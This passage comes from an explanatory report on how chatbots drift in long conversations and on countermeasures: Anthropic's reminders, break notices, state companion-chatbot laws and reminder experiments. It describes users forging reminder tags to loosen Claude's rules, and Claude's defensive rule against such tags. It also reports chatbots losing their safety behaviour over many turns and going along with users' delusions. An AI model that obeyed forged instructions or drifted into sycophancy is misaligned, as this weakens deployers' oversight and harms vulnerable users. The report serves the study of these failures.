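This can lead Claude to treat Anthropic's words as the user's, and to answer the novelist's question about the funeral as though the novelist had also asked for tougher criticism. Anthropic tried to prevent this by explaining in the Sonnet 4.5 prompt that Anthropic adds the reminders. The published Opus 4.1 prompt contains no such explanation, so if that model received reminders, it had to infer where they came from.

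Anyone can type the same tags, so Claude may also mistake a user's words for Anthropic's. A user could end a message with a fake reminder saying that the usual rules no longer apply in long conversations. The Sonnet 4.5 prompt had no defence against this, as it described the tags as Anthropic's and did not mention that users could imitate them.

Anthropic added a rule to the November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, which appears in its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). (Anthropic translates the titles of these pages but leaves the prompts in English.) The company promised never to send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values. It also noted that users can add tagged text to their own messages, and even claim that it comes from Anthropic, so Claude should be cautious with such text if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with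 its values.

The rule lets Claude respond safely without knowing who wrote the text. If a tagged passage loosens the restrictions, it cannot be from Anthropic, so Claude has reason to distrust it. If the passage makes Claude more careful, a mistake about its author usually does little harm, as when a user forges a reminder against emojis and gets fewer of them.

A user might paste in a document in which a third party has written a false reminder to find fault with everything the user writes. The promise about loosened restrictions would not help Claude detect this reminder, because it tightens Claude's behaviour, though Claude might still ignore it as irrelevant or unkind. The rule also relies on Claude's judgement of what conflicts with its values, and drift could affect that judgement.

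A more direct solution is to label the text correctly. Anthropic's developer guide describes how to insert a separate instruction, labeled as the deployer's, partway through a conversation. Claude gives this instruction priority over the user's messages, and the user cannot create one just by typing tags. However, according to the guide, Claude resists even instructions with this label if they appear to work against the user, and two newer models may ignore a labeled instruction if it directly follows a tool's output.

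OpenDev's developers deliberately labelled their reminders as user messages. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that, in their early experiments, the model complied with such reminders noticeably more often than with those labelled as system messages. A deployer may therefore have to choose between a reminder that the model follows more reliably and one whose origin is clear. Anthropic's consumer prompts from November 2026 still describe the reminder as an addition to the user's message.

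### How Anthropic changed the wording

Anthropic rewrote its explanation of the reminder several times but kept the basic instruction to follow it when relevant.

| Prompt | How Anthropic described the reminder | Rule about tags in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude "may forget its instructions" | None |
| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Claude "may forget its instructions" | Be cautious if the text conflicts with Claude's values |
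| Opus 4.5, 18 January 2026 | It exists to help Claude "remember its instructions" | Same as in November |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | It helps Claude "keep its instructions" | Be cautious in general, and especially if the text conflicts with Claude's values |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | It helps Claude "keep its instructions" | Same as in June |

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the explanation into a new section about reminders and warnings. That section listed five other reminders, including ones about images, cybersecurity and ethics, and described the long-conversation reminder separately. In January 2026, Anthropic added the long-conversation reminder to the main list. The shorter wording of June 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic used it again in a prompt of 24 July.

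A small change to the rule about tags broadened it. The Opus 4.5 prompt required Claude to be cautious if tagged text conflicted with its values. The later version adds the word "especially", which extends some caution to all tagged text in a user's message. Anthropic did not make this change in the November prompt for an older model, in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), where caution still applies only to text that pushes against Claude's values.

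The instructions on mental health changed more. The Sonnet 4.5 prompt and the copied reminder both refer to signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms. In the Opus 4.5 prompt of 24 November 2025, Anthropic changed this to signs that someone "is unknowingly experiencing" them, which is a somewhat higher threshold. It also removed the words about not sugar-coating concerns, and replaced the warning about "escalating detachment from reality" with a broader instruction to watch for mental health problems and show consistent care.

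The same prompt adds that reasonable disagreements between the user and Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality." Under the earlier wording, Claude could have seen a scientist who kept defending an unusual hypothesis against its objections as losing touch with reality, particularly after a reminder to criticise theories and watch for psychosis. With the new sentence, Claude should not treat persistence in an argument as a symptom. The sentence doesn't explain how to decide which disagreements are reasonable, which is the hard part when the user and Claude disagree about a blinking porch light.

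Anthropic marks later changes on the Opus 4.5 page but does not explain them there. User complaints may have prompted the new sentence, but nothing in the prompt confirms this. Anthropic may have added the sentence to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts a few days earlier, since Willison (2025) noted that those prompts gained another line from the Opus 4.5 prompt on 19 November.

Anthropic's 2026 prompts further limit what Claude may tell users about their mental health. In the June prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic instructed Claude not to make claims about anyone's mental state or name a diagnosis the person had not mentioned. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the September prompt for Fable 5's successor, keeps both rules. Claude should still raise concerns if it notices signs of mania or psychosis, so it has to describe what worries it without labelling the person.

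Another 2026 instruction, in the prompts for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, covers mental health problems that become clear partway through a conversation. Claude should raise its concerns kindly and redirect the conversation if necessary, but it should not recount the conversation or review its own earlier behaviour in the reply. This spares the user a lecture, but Claude may stop supporting a false belief without acknowledging that it supported the belief a few turns earlier.

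Anthropic also put some rules for long conversations in the system prompt itself. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt of 9 November, the company told Claude to judge weapons-related requests by the conversation's cumulative output, and to stop even if each step seemed small and it had already helped. This discourages Claude from imitating its earlier replies, and nobody could mistake a rule in the system prompt for the user's words. But the rule may lose influence in a long conversation, like any other part of that prompt.

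The system prompts still give the clearest public statement of the reminder's purpose, which is to help Claude keep its instructions in mind. That purpose fits a text that repeats the system prompt, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose these eight passages. The prompts also do not show whether Anthropic has updated the reminder. If the 2025 text remained in use after the November revision, Claude would read the milder instructions on mental health at the start of a conversation and the older, blunter ones immediately before its reply.

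## Addressing the person: break notices, time limits and ended chats

Anthropic writes Claude's long-conversation reminder for the model to read. A break notice is addressed to the user and doesn't change the model's context. A time limit makes the user stop for a while, but it can also leave the conversation intact.

### ChatGPT's break notices

ChatGPT began suggesting breaks on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up, which opens with "Just checking in" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The user can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful." OpenAI did not say how long a session must last before the notice appears, and it planned to keep adjusting the timing.

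OpenAI presented the notice as a way to keep users in control of their time, and discussed problems with ChatGPT's replies separately. The company had withdrawn an update earlier that year because it made ChatGPT too agreeable. Its GPT-4o model had also sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

A pause does not correct replies like these. Suppose the woman who suspects her neighbour's porch light sees the notice after sixty turns, closes the app and reopens the same chat the next morning. The context still contains her table of messages and every reply in which the chatbot helped her fill it in. A night's sleep or a talk with the neighbour might still change her mind.

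### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

Three weeks later, on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. It wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but later give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages.

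"Degrade" is a slightly misleading word, because a long conversation does not undo any training. The same model answers the first message and the five-hundredth, and only the context differs. The post confirms that the problem exists, but it gives no failure rates or conversation lengths, so it does not show how common the problem was.

OpenAI listed break notices among its existing safeguards, along with a classifier to block replies that violate the model's safety training. Such a filter can catch a bad reply however the conversation led to it, but OpenAI admitted that the classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The company also promised to strengthen its safeguards for long conversations but did not explain how. It was preparing an update to GPT-5 that would bring users back to reality instead of exploring a dangerous belief with them. Its example was a person who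 had not slept for two nights and felt able to drive around the clock.

OpenAI was also researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. Starting a new chat removes the drifted replies from the context, but it also removes the user's warning unless the deployer carries it over. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes for risks that emerge gradually.

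OpenAI wrote in a later post, *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, that it had re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The August post did not mention this step. The earlier replies are still in the conversation when the safer model takes over, so it has to avoid continuing their pattern as well as behave well in a fresh chat.

After these changes, OpenAI reported that its updated model was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That figure is about the model's replies, so it isn't evidence about the break notices.

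### What New York and California require

New York and California require companion chatbots to show users regular notices. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

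California has since replaced its notice rule with a law known as Adam's Law, whose main requirements begin in July 2027.

| | New York, § 1702 | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | From 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2026 | From 1 July 2027 |
| Who receives notices | All users | Users the operator knows are under 18 | Users under 18, or all users if the operator does not determine ages |
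| When | At the start, at most once a day, then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | Periodically in long interactions, with no fixed interval |
| Required message | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human | The user is interacting with an AI; usage reminders are also required |
| Default time limit | None | None | One hour per session and two hours per day |

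The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), which does not require the operator to suggest a break. The operator can give the notice verbally or in writing, and the section does not specify whether it should appear in a separate pop-up or in the chatbot's reply. If the chatbot states in a reply that it is not human, that sentence stays in the context and the model will read it again on every later turn.

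The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reviewed a version of SB 243 that required notices for all users at the start of a chat and every three hours. The final law limited the three-hour rule to known minors. Operators had to tell adults that they were talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot was human.

The two states also enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but individuals cannot sue. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

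Drift can appear well before three hours have passed. A user who sends a message every two minutes completes 90 turns in that time, and Li and colleagues measured drift within eight turns in older models. The rules also count hours of continuing use, but drift depends on what is in the context. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours, eats dinner and returns to the same conversation might never reach the three-hour mark, even though everything from before dinner is still in the context.

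### From notices to time limits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

Adam's Law repeals the three-hour notice from 1 January 2027, but its own notices and time limits do not become mandatory until 1 July. For those six months, California will not require regular notices for minors. A competing bill would have kept the three-hour notice, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). New York's rule will still apply, so an operator that uses one design in both states would continue to show a notice in California.

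From July, operators must by default limit users under 18 to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) allows only a parent to change these limits, and only through an account linked to the child's.

The session limit works much like Bing's turn cap. At one message every two minutes, an hour allows 30 turns, the same as Bing's highest published cap. The main difference is that Bing originally made users clear the context after reaching the cap, which Adam's Law does not require. For users aged 16 and 17, the law expressly lets operators store past conversations so that users can continue them later. It also does not specify how long a user must stay away before starting a new session. A 17-year-old could therefore stop after an hour, take a short break and return to the same drifted conversation.

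The law does more to stop one conversation from affecting the next. Operators must by default turn off "persistent conversational memory", the use of past conversations in new ones. They can make an exception for 16- and 17-year-olds if they effectively protect their safety measures from weakening. The law's examples of such protection include "limits on multiturn conversations," which could mean something close to a turn cap.

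In October 2024, Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, announced a notice for users who had spent an hour in one session. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually reduce that allowance. Ending the chats removes any chance of drift, but it also prevents harmless or helpful conversations.

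Newer laws also regulate what a chatbot writes. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a separate law that prohibits 12 categories of companion-chatbot features for minors, starting 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the prohibited features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a court could also shut down the chatbot.

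Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, flattering children excessively or discouraging them from taking breaks. Chatbots can do all of these in long conversations. For example, a chatbot that takes a name and writes that it dreads the end of the chat would be claiming consciousness and might also be discouraging a break. A company that tests only the first few turns could miss such replies, so rules about content give it a reason to test long conversations too.

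Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, but only some require operators to repeat this during long conversations. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

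### Whether notices help or hurt

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defended the notices in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argued that people who know a chatbot is an AI can still begin to treat it as human and become attached to it, and that a notice interrupts that process.

On this argument, a notice can work even if it tells users nothing new. But it has to interrupt them, and people tend to dismiss a pop-up they have seen many times. Someone who already knows the chatbot is an AI may also see no conflict between that fact and their attachment to it.

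A notice could also harm someone in distress. Suppose a man has told only a chatbot that he feels hopeless. He knows it is software, but he feels heard nowhere else. A reminder that he is not talking to a human might make him feel more alone, or end the conversation before he has accepted a referral to a crisis line. Other people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person and cannot gossip about them, and the same reminder might not bother them.

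An operator can partly reduce this risk by showing the notice early, at a calmer point in the conversation. New York allows at most three hours between notices, so the operator cannot postpone one when a crisis begins just before the deadline. Where no law requires the notice to say that the chatbot is not human, an operator can suggest a break without saying so, as ChatGPT's pop-up does.

Time spent chatting would be a poor measure of whether notices work. If a user closes the app because a notice hurt him, his shorter session would look like a success. A fair trial would randomly assign similar users to receive notices or not, and also ask them about loneliness, distress and contact with other people. To learn about false beliefs, researchers would have to ask about those too, since someone can take every suggested break and still believe that a porch light is sending messages.

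OpenAI's August 2025 posts do not include the share of people who stopped chatting after a break notice. The annual reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027 will not provide this figure either, because operators must count their crisis referrals but not their break notices. The independent audits under Adam's Law may be more useful, because auditors must describe how an operator tested whether its protective measures worked, and the operator must publish a summary. But the first audits for existing chatbots are not due until 1 January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

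### When Claude ends a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. The user can't send any more messages in an ended chat, as with a turn cap, but the feature has a different purpose. Anthropic developed it mainly through its research on model welfare, the question of whether an AI model has interests that deserve protection. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and described the feature as a precaution with little downside.

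The decision followed pre-release tests of Opus 4. Anthropic reported that the model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks and showed "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it also tended to end harmful exchanges when it could. Most of these cases involved users who persisted with abuse or harmful requests after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

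Claude should end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

These conditions exclude most drifted conversations. In the cases Anthropic describes, the user is causing the problem and Claude is still refusing, whereas in a drifted conversation the chatbot may have stopped refusing. The woman with the porch light is polite and the chatbot agrees with her, so neither has a reason to end the chat. A model that no longer recognises a false belief is also a poor judge of whether the conversation should stop.

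After Claude ends a chat, the user can immediately start another. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue in a new branch, which leaves out everything after that message. Anthropic allows this so that people do not lose important long conversations. Editing the tenth message of a sixty-turn chat, for example, keeps the first nine turns and removes the rest from the model's context.

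Editing an earlier message could therefore help with drift even when Claude has not ended the conversation. It removes the later replies but keeps the useful early material that a reset would lose. However, the user has to notice that the chat has gone wrong and choose a message from before it did. A programmer whose chatbot has started repeating a bug can probably do that, but someone who has come to share a delusion with a chatbot probably cannot.

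## Choosing a reminder's content and timing: what experiments found

A deployer that chooses a reminder over a break notice still has to decide what to write in it, when to send it and how long to keep it in the context. Several research groups have compared reminder designs in simulated conversations.

### Drift that levels off

Dongre and colleagues used two kinds of conversation. In the first, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns under three fixed rules: exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone, and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made requests at odds with the rules, first for a more conversational style and then for a personal anecdote. The second kind came from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The model under test played the customer, with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight.

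The reminders restated the original rules or goal at turns 3 and 6 of the rewriting task and at turns 4 and 7 of the customer-service task. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

To measure drift, the researchers compared each model with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation together with the original goal. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the tested model gives token y the probability q(y) and GPT-4.1 gives it p(y), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when both models give every token the same probability. If there are only two possible tokens, and the tested model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while GPT-4.1 gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. A good reply can still have a high divergence, because two models can phrase the same answer differently.

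Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next with this equation:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, g is the systematic change, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. The equation fitted to the data uses a straight line, a + bD, for g. If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below.

If a is 6, b is −0.5 and the random part is zero, a conversation that starts at a divergence of 4 changes by 6 − 2 = 4 and reaches 8. It then rises to 10, 11 and 11.5, and levels off at 12. If one reminder takes off 4, the divergence drops from 12 to 8 and then climbs back through 10 and 11. If a reminder takes off 4 at every turn, the divergence settles at 4 instead of 12. On this account, a single reminder reduces divergence for a few turns, and only repeated reminders lower the level at which it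 settles.

In the customer-service task, the reminders had a modest effect on divergence and a larger effect on consistency with the customer's goal and character, as scored by o1, another OpenAI model.

| Model | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Change | o1's score out of 5, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | −7.5% | 2.8, 3.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | −6.5% | 2.9, 3.4 |
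| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | −11.8% | 2.7, 3.4 |

These are averages over all turns, including the three before the first reminder, so they understate the effect on later turns. Divergence usually dropped right after a reminder but then sometimes rose again, as in the example with a single reminder. The paper also lists a drop of about 31% for LLaMA 3.1 8B, on a much smaller scale and without explaining the difference.

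The evidence for the equation itself is weaker. The estimated level for LLaMA 3.1 8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders, but the level for the 70B model rose from 14.8 to 15.7. In three of the six fits, *b* was close to −1. At exactly −1, the next value is *a* plus random variation, regardless of the current value, so numbers varying randomly around a fixed average would give the same result. For LLaMA 3.1 8B with reminders, *b* was −2.44, a value at which the equation never settles because each deviation leads to a larger one in the opposite direction. An eight-turn conversation also contains only seven changes to fit. The data show that divergence stayed within a range but do not establish why.

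### Five reminder designs compared

Leins and colleagues found no sign that drift levelled off in their experiment. They asked models to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, which they call turns, 14 of them from the student. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student in different conversations, and DeepSeek always played the friend. The student had frequent symptoms in half of the conversations and occasional symptoms in the other half.

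After every four messages, all four models rated the student's latest replies on 18 symptoms from a standard ADHD questionnaire. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. Without any reminder, the average total fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the seventh. The student was distracted and restless at the start but showed few symptoms by the end.

The researchers ran 1,200 conversations, 200 in each of six conditions. On the fixed schedule, the reminder came three times, after messages 8, 16 and 24. In the other version, it came up to five times, whenever the score had moved by about 4.3 points from that conversation's first rating.

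| Reminder | Timing | First and last score | Points lost per rating after the second | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5, 7.6 | 2.39 | None |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | Fixed | 26.9, 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | On detected drift | 26.6, 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3, 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
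| Full persona | On detected drift | 26.2, 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Instruction naming the behaviour that had slipped | On detected drift | 26.6, 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Every reminder slowed the decline without stopping it. The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, because no reminder could come earlier. Without reminders, the student lost about 8 points before the second rating and about 12 after it. In the most successful condition, the student lost 7.7 points in total, about 6 of them before the first reminder. An earlier reminder might have prevented some of that loss, but the experiment did not test one.

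### Full text or a short pointer

The two-sentence reminder was an instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt and reflect it naturally. The longer reminder repeated the whole persona description, including the student's lost belongings, unfinished projects and interruptions. The longer one worked better overall, by 0.28 points per rating, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Leins and colleagues analyzed frequent and occasional symptoms separately. With occasional symptoms, the short reminder was not clearly better than no reminder.

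A pointer, such as an instruction to remember the system prompt, works only if the model can still use the text it refers to. It may therefore fail in a long chat if the system prompt has lost influence. A pointer also could not have replaced the four passages of Claude's reminder that were missing from Sonnet 4.5's published prompt, because the prompt had no corresponding text to refer to.

A full-text reminder can be short. Ding and colleagues tested reminders of about 30, 75 and 200 tokens on models that had read a long coding session. The shortest described the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no sense of continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. With that reminder, three of four Claude models got the top score for assistant-like manner, and the longer versions did about equally well.

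The short sentence covered only one kind of behaviour. When the researchers asked for a single computer command without explanation, models that had read only this sentence complied about 30% of the time. Adding an example of a bare command raised compliance to at least 93%. A deployer with eight concerns may therefore need eight passages, though each could be short.

### General or specific wording

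Leins and colleagues got the 87% result by using a second model as a monitor. It read the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its first one. It then wrote two to four sentences of instructions for the student's next reply. If the student had stopped interrupting, for example, the instruction might be to cut in on the friend's next question.

This design needs further tests because the instructions and the measure of their success were based on the same 18 symptoms. When the rating for restlessness falls, the monitor issues an instruction to show more restlessness, and the next rating goes up. The student may not have become more convincing in any other way. A fairer test would use a different questionnaire, or people who know students with ADHD, to judge the result.

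The monitor's instructions also differed from the other reminders in several ways, any of which could account for part of the gain. They used recent conversation and item-by-item ratings, a second model wrote them afresh each time, and the software sent them only when it detected drift. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the specific instructions on a fixed schedule, or by withholding the ratings from the monitor.

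The monitor's instructions were meant to return the student to the conversation's first rating, so if the model had played the persona badly from the start, they would have preserved the mistake. The four judges' ratings were very similar, but the judges were the same models that played the students, and no person checked their ratings.

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested reminder wording more simply, using 28 rules that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or never using the letter "y". In one experiment, all the earlier replies followed the rule except one, which the researchers placed five turns before the end. Their software then either just repeated the rule or also explained what had been wrong. It did the same after any further violation. The table gives the share of final replies that followed the rule, averaged over conversations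 of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

| Model | No reminder | Rule repeated | Mistake explained and rule repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.4% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 84.3% | 86.3% |

Explaining the mistake in the reminder added at most two points. A rule about bullet points is already specific, so there is little to explain. When a persona has 18 symptoms, however, the model has to identify which ones are missing, so a specific instruction could help much more.

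Naming the unwanted behaviour can also reduce compliance. In another version, the software explained the mistake, supplied a corrected reply and repeated the rule. In ten-turn conversations, Gemma 7B's compliance with rules on security and values fell from 61% to 44%. Many of these rules ban particular words, and Robinette and colleagues attribute the drop to repeated exposure to those words. The larger Gemma model did not have this problem at that length.

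Part of a reminder's effect may not depend on its content. Ding and colleagues tested this with placebo reminders, which had the same form as the real one but covered an irrelevant topic. After long coding sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 out of 3 for assistant-like manner. A short exchange about being an AI assistant, with the example command, raised this to 2.91. A similar exchange about converting units raised it to 2.00, about a third of the gain.

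On unrelated formatting tasks, the pass rate was 90% with the real reminder, 89% with the placebo and 82% with neither. Neither Dongre and colleagues nor Leins and colleagues tested a placebo, so any new instruction that interrupted the conversation might have produced some of the improvement they measured.

Relevant content still mattered for the model's manner, but the size of the gain is open to the same objection as the 87% result, because the reminder nearly supplied the answer. The reminder stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the test then asked which kind of code it found most beautiful. When the researchers instead restated the goal of the coding session, which gives no guidance on how the model should talk about itself, the effect faded towards the level without a reminder.

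*The Compliance Gap* (2026), which concerns instructions about how an AI system should carry out a task, is also relevant to wording. Compliance with the same instructions was 26% when they appeared in a tool's description and 65% when the researchers repeated them. But what the instruction asked for explained four times as much of the variation as where it appeared.

### A fixed schedule or detected drift

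Leins and colleagues found no clear advantage in waiting for drift before sending a reminder rather than following a fixed schedule. The difference was 0.11 points per rating, small enough to be due to chance. The typical conversation received five short reminders or four full ones when detection triggered them, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

One reason is that a scheduled reminder can come before the behaviour changes, while one triggered by detection can come only afterwards. The trigger was also sensitive, because a student who typically lost about 20 points over the conversation soon crossed the threshold of 4.3. A higher threshold would have produced fewer reminders, but each would have come later.

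The main benefit of detection in a consumer chatbot might be avoiding unnecessary reminders, but the experiment could not show this. Leins and colleagues chose personas that were known to drift, so nearly every conversation needed help. In a consumer service, most long conversations may need none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 long conversations are going wrong. A length threshold would trigger a reminder in all 1,000. A detector that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would trigger one in 67. It would spare more than 900 users an unnecessary change in the chatbot's manner, but miss two who needed a reminder.

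Lapses are also easier to detect with some instructions than with others. A program can spot a missing bullet point with almost no computation. To rate the student, Leins and colleagues had four models each fill in an 18-item questionnaire every four messages. Whether a chatbot has become too agreeable is even harder to judge, because the same warm reply can suit one user and mislead another.

A deployer can use both methods, with a schedule for simple rules and a monitor for the rest. If the 87% reduction holds up, its contrast with the 27–38% reductions suggests using the monitor mainly to decide what the reminder should say.

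### One reply or every later one

Leins and colleagues inserted each reminder for a single reply and then removed it from the context. Each rating covered two of the student's replies, so the reminder was present for only one of them. On the fixed schedule with the full persona, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when a reminder was inserted between them, and fell by an average of 5.2 when none was. The 5.2-point drop includes the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast.

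A follow-up shows more clearly how briefly the effect lasted. The researchers ran 400 more conversations with five reminders instead of three. At the sixth rating, students with the frequent full reminder had just received one, and they scored 4.6 points higher than students on the original schedule, who had not. Both groups received a reminder before the last rating, and their scores were nearly the same (13.6 and 13.2), so the two extra reminders had left almost no lasting benefit.

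That is somewhat surprising, because the replies written under a reminder stayed in the conversation after the reminder was gone. If models imitate their earlier replies, those good examples should have helped. Perhaps there were too few of them compared with the replies in which the persona had faded.

Ding and colleagues left their reminder in the context, and its effect on the model's manner lasted much longer. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored close to the maximum about 100 messages later, and repeating the reminder every 30 messages made no visible difference. But the pass rate for formatting, which rose from 82% to 95% immediately after the reminder, fell to 85% about 100 messages later. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference in duration to leaving the reminder in place, but a deployer could test this by changing only whether the reminder stays in the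 context.

Robinette and colleagues compared repeating the rule in every user message with giving it once at the start or not at all. They also rewrote the earlier replies so that either all of them followed the rule or all broke it. The figures below are for Llama 3 70B after 50 turns and cover only style rules, which a model rarely follows by accident.

| Earlier replies | Rule never given | Rule given once | Rule in every message |
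|---|---|---|---|
| All followed the rule | 58% | 88% | 92% |
| All broke the rule | 2% | 22% | 30% |

The model followed a rule more often when it had never read the rule but the earlier replies set the right example than when it had read the rule 50 times but those replies set the wrong one. In ten-turn conversations with bad examples, the model still followed the rule 65% of the time when it was repeated, so the examples appear to have more effect as they accumulate. The results varied by model, and repeating the rule made almost no difference for Gemma 7B.

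This favours reminding early, while the earlier replies are still good. The reminder then has little to counteract, and each further good reply gives the model another example to follow. After dozens of bad replies, a reminder has to counteract most of the context. The single slip in the other experiment was much easier to correct, at least for Gemma 2 27B.

Constant repetition has drawbacks besides the extra tokens. Li and colleagues tried repeating the system prompt before every user message, but their method of increasing the model's attention to the prompt better balanced following instructions with general performance. Robinette and colleagues had mixed results with a similar method, which raised Gemma 2 27B's average compliance from 46% to 83%, the largest gain in their study, but lowered Gemma 7B's from 57% to 41%.

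### From role-play to real users

Leins and colleagues delivered their reminder in the user's part of the conversation, as Anthropic does with Claude's. Ding and colleagues found that this placement worked slightly better than the system prompt for four Claude models, by 0.15 to 0.43 points out of 3, although the version in the conversation also included the example command. Robinette and colleagues used no system prompts, so their results do not show how a deployer's instruction fares against a user's.

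In the ADHD experiment, the model drifted out of an unusual role, and the reminder was meant to restore it. Claude's reminder is mostly meant to do the opposite, bringing the model back from a role or from easy agreement to the behaviour that Anthropic trained. That could be easier because training supports it, or harder because the user may not want it. The simulated friend in the experiment asked kind, open questions and never objected to the student's symptoms. A user who believes that a porch light is sending messages may argue with the first critical reply, and keep arguing after a reminder that lasts for one reply has gone.

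In their rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues included a user who pushed back, but they counted every departure from the original rules as drift. In an ordinary chat, a user who asks for a more conversational style should usually get one. A reminder that restores the original rules in such a case makes the chatbot worse for that user.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. In the human conversations, sycophancy on one side predicted more of it on the other side at the next step, whereas in the simulated ones the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Tests that use only simulated users may therefore never produce the mutual agreement that a reminder is meant to interrupt.

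The conversations were also short compared with the cases that worried Anthropic. Robinette and colleagues' 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens because the questions and answers were brief. The student in the ADHD experiment wrote only 14 replies.

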